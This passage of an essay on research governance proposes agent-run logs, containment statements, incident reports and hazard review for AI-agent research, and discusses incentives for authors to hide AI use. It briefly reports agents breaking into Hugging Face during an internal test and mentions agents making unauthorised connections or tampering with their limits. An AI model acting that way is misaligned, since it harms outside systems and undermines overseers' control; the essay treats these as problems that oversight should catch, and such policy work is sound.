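Logs of agent runs would mostly improve accuracy. Suppose an agent tests 100 useless ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. On average, five will appear to work, and the chance that at least one will is over 99%. A paper that reported only the apparent successes would be badly misleading, but a log of all 100 tests would expose the problem. Logs could also record attempts to get around restrictions.

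Few reviewers would read a log of millions of lines, so a conference could have authors deposit the complete log when they submit, provide a short summary, and open the log to inspectors if the organisers selected the paper for an audit. Some authors would not comply. *Science* requires authors to share data and code, but according to Phelan, only 69% of the 2,680 papers it published between 2021 and 2024 shared data.

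**Containment statements** would describe what the agents could connect to, who could stop them, and who had tested the environment. Editors couldn't verify much of this, but they also don't inspect the hospitals where medical studies take place. NeurIPS expects authors to follow their institution's approval process for research on people. For research using agents that can start training runs or use the internet, it could similarly ask for approval from a safety committee like the one in the draft funding condition. Editors would then only have to confirm that the approval was genuine, and privately funded researchers at the institution would also need it to publish.

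**Incident reports** would show readers whether an agent had made an unauthorised connection or tampered with its limits during the study. Publication often comes months after an experiment, too late to warn a victim, so authors would still have to immediately notify anyone affected. A published report could help other laboratories avoid the same mistake, as long as admitting an incident didn't count against the paper.

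**Review of hazardous results** goes furthest, because it could stop or delay publication. In one case from biology, a US advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* in 2011 to leave out details of how two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published the work.

It would be hard to withhold a paper on a technique that greatly speeds up AI self-improvement. AI researchers often post papers before any conference reviews them, so a conference that found a danger would usually be too late. arXiv would have to hold risky papers back, but its volunteer moderators already struggle with the number of submissions and don't peer review them. A review at the researchers' own institution before they post the paper looks more practical. Reviewers from competing companies would have a conflict of interest,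 since they could see a rival's method early or delay its publication. A private journal is free to refuse a paper, but a government order to withhold one could be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

Containment statements seem the best of these to try first. They are short, they cover how the research was done rather than its ideas, and a conference could test them for a year without rejecting any papers over them.

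### Unpublished research and penalties for candour

A publication rule applies only to people who want to publish in that venue. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and no journal had any control over how the company ran it. Frontier developers keep many of their methods secret and release other findings on their own websites. If conferences demanded logs or incident reports, a company could stop submitting the affected work and lose little but some prestige. The demands would fall mostly on universities, which have far fewer agents. Information about companies' internal research has to come from their reports to governments or from auditors.

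For researchers who do publish, the greatest weakness of disclosure rules is that honesty can count against them. The researchers He and Bu suggest that authors may hide AI use because they fear stricter scrutiny, biased reviews or damage to their reputation. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville rejects their description of this concealment as a cautious approach. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn calls it "a lie" and compares it to concealing a conflict of interest. Glynn also wants publishers to remove ambiguous exemptions such as "light editing".

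Glynn is right about the ethics, and his comparison also suggests a way to change the incentives. Authors who declare that a company paid for their study aren't admitting to breaking a rule, but those who tell NeurIPS that AI wrote most of their position paper effectively are.

This can reward concealment. ICLR accepted 27.4% of papers in 2026. If disclosing heavy AI use lowered an author's chance of acceptance to 22.4%, and rejection were the only penalty for hiding it, the author would do better to hide it unless the chance of being caught were above about 18%. Suspensions and retractions add to the penalty, and *Publisher AI Policies Have Changed. Your Disclosure Practices Probably Haven’t* (Nair, 2026) notes that some recent retractions involved undisclosed AI help. But about 40 authors use AI for each one who discloses it, so most evidently expect to get away with it.

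Organisers could make disclosure less risky for authors by collecting it on a separate form and withholding it from reviewers until they have scored the papers, much as the ICLR workshop did with The AI Scientist. They could also reserve the harshest penalties for false statements. NeurIPS did a little of this in its position-paper track, where it rejected 22 papers with scores as low as 50% because their authors had denied using AI or left the question unanswered. Papers with the same scores could remain under consideration if their authors had admitted using AI.
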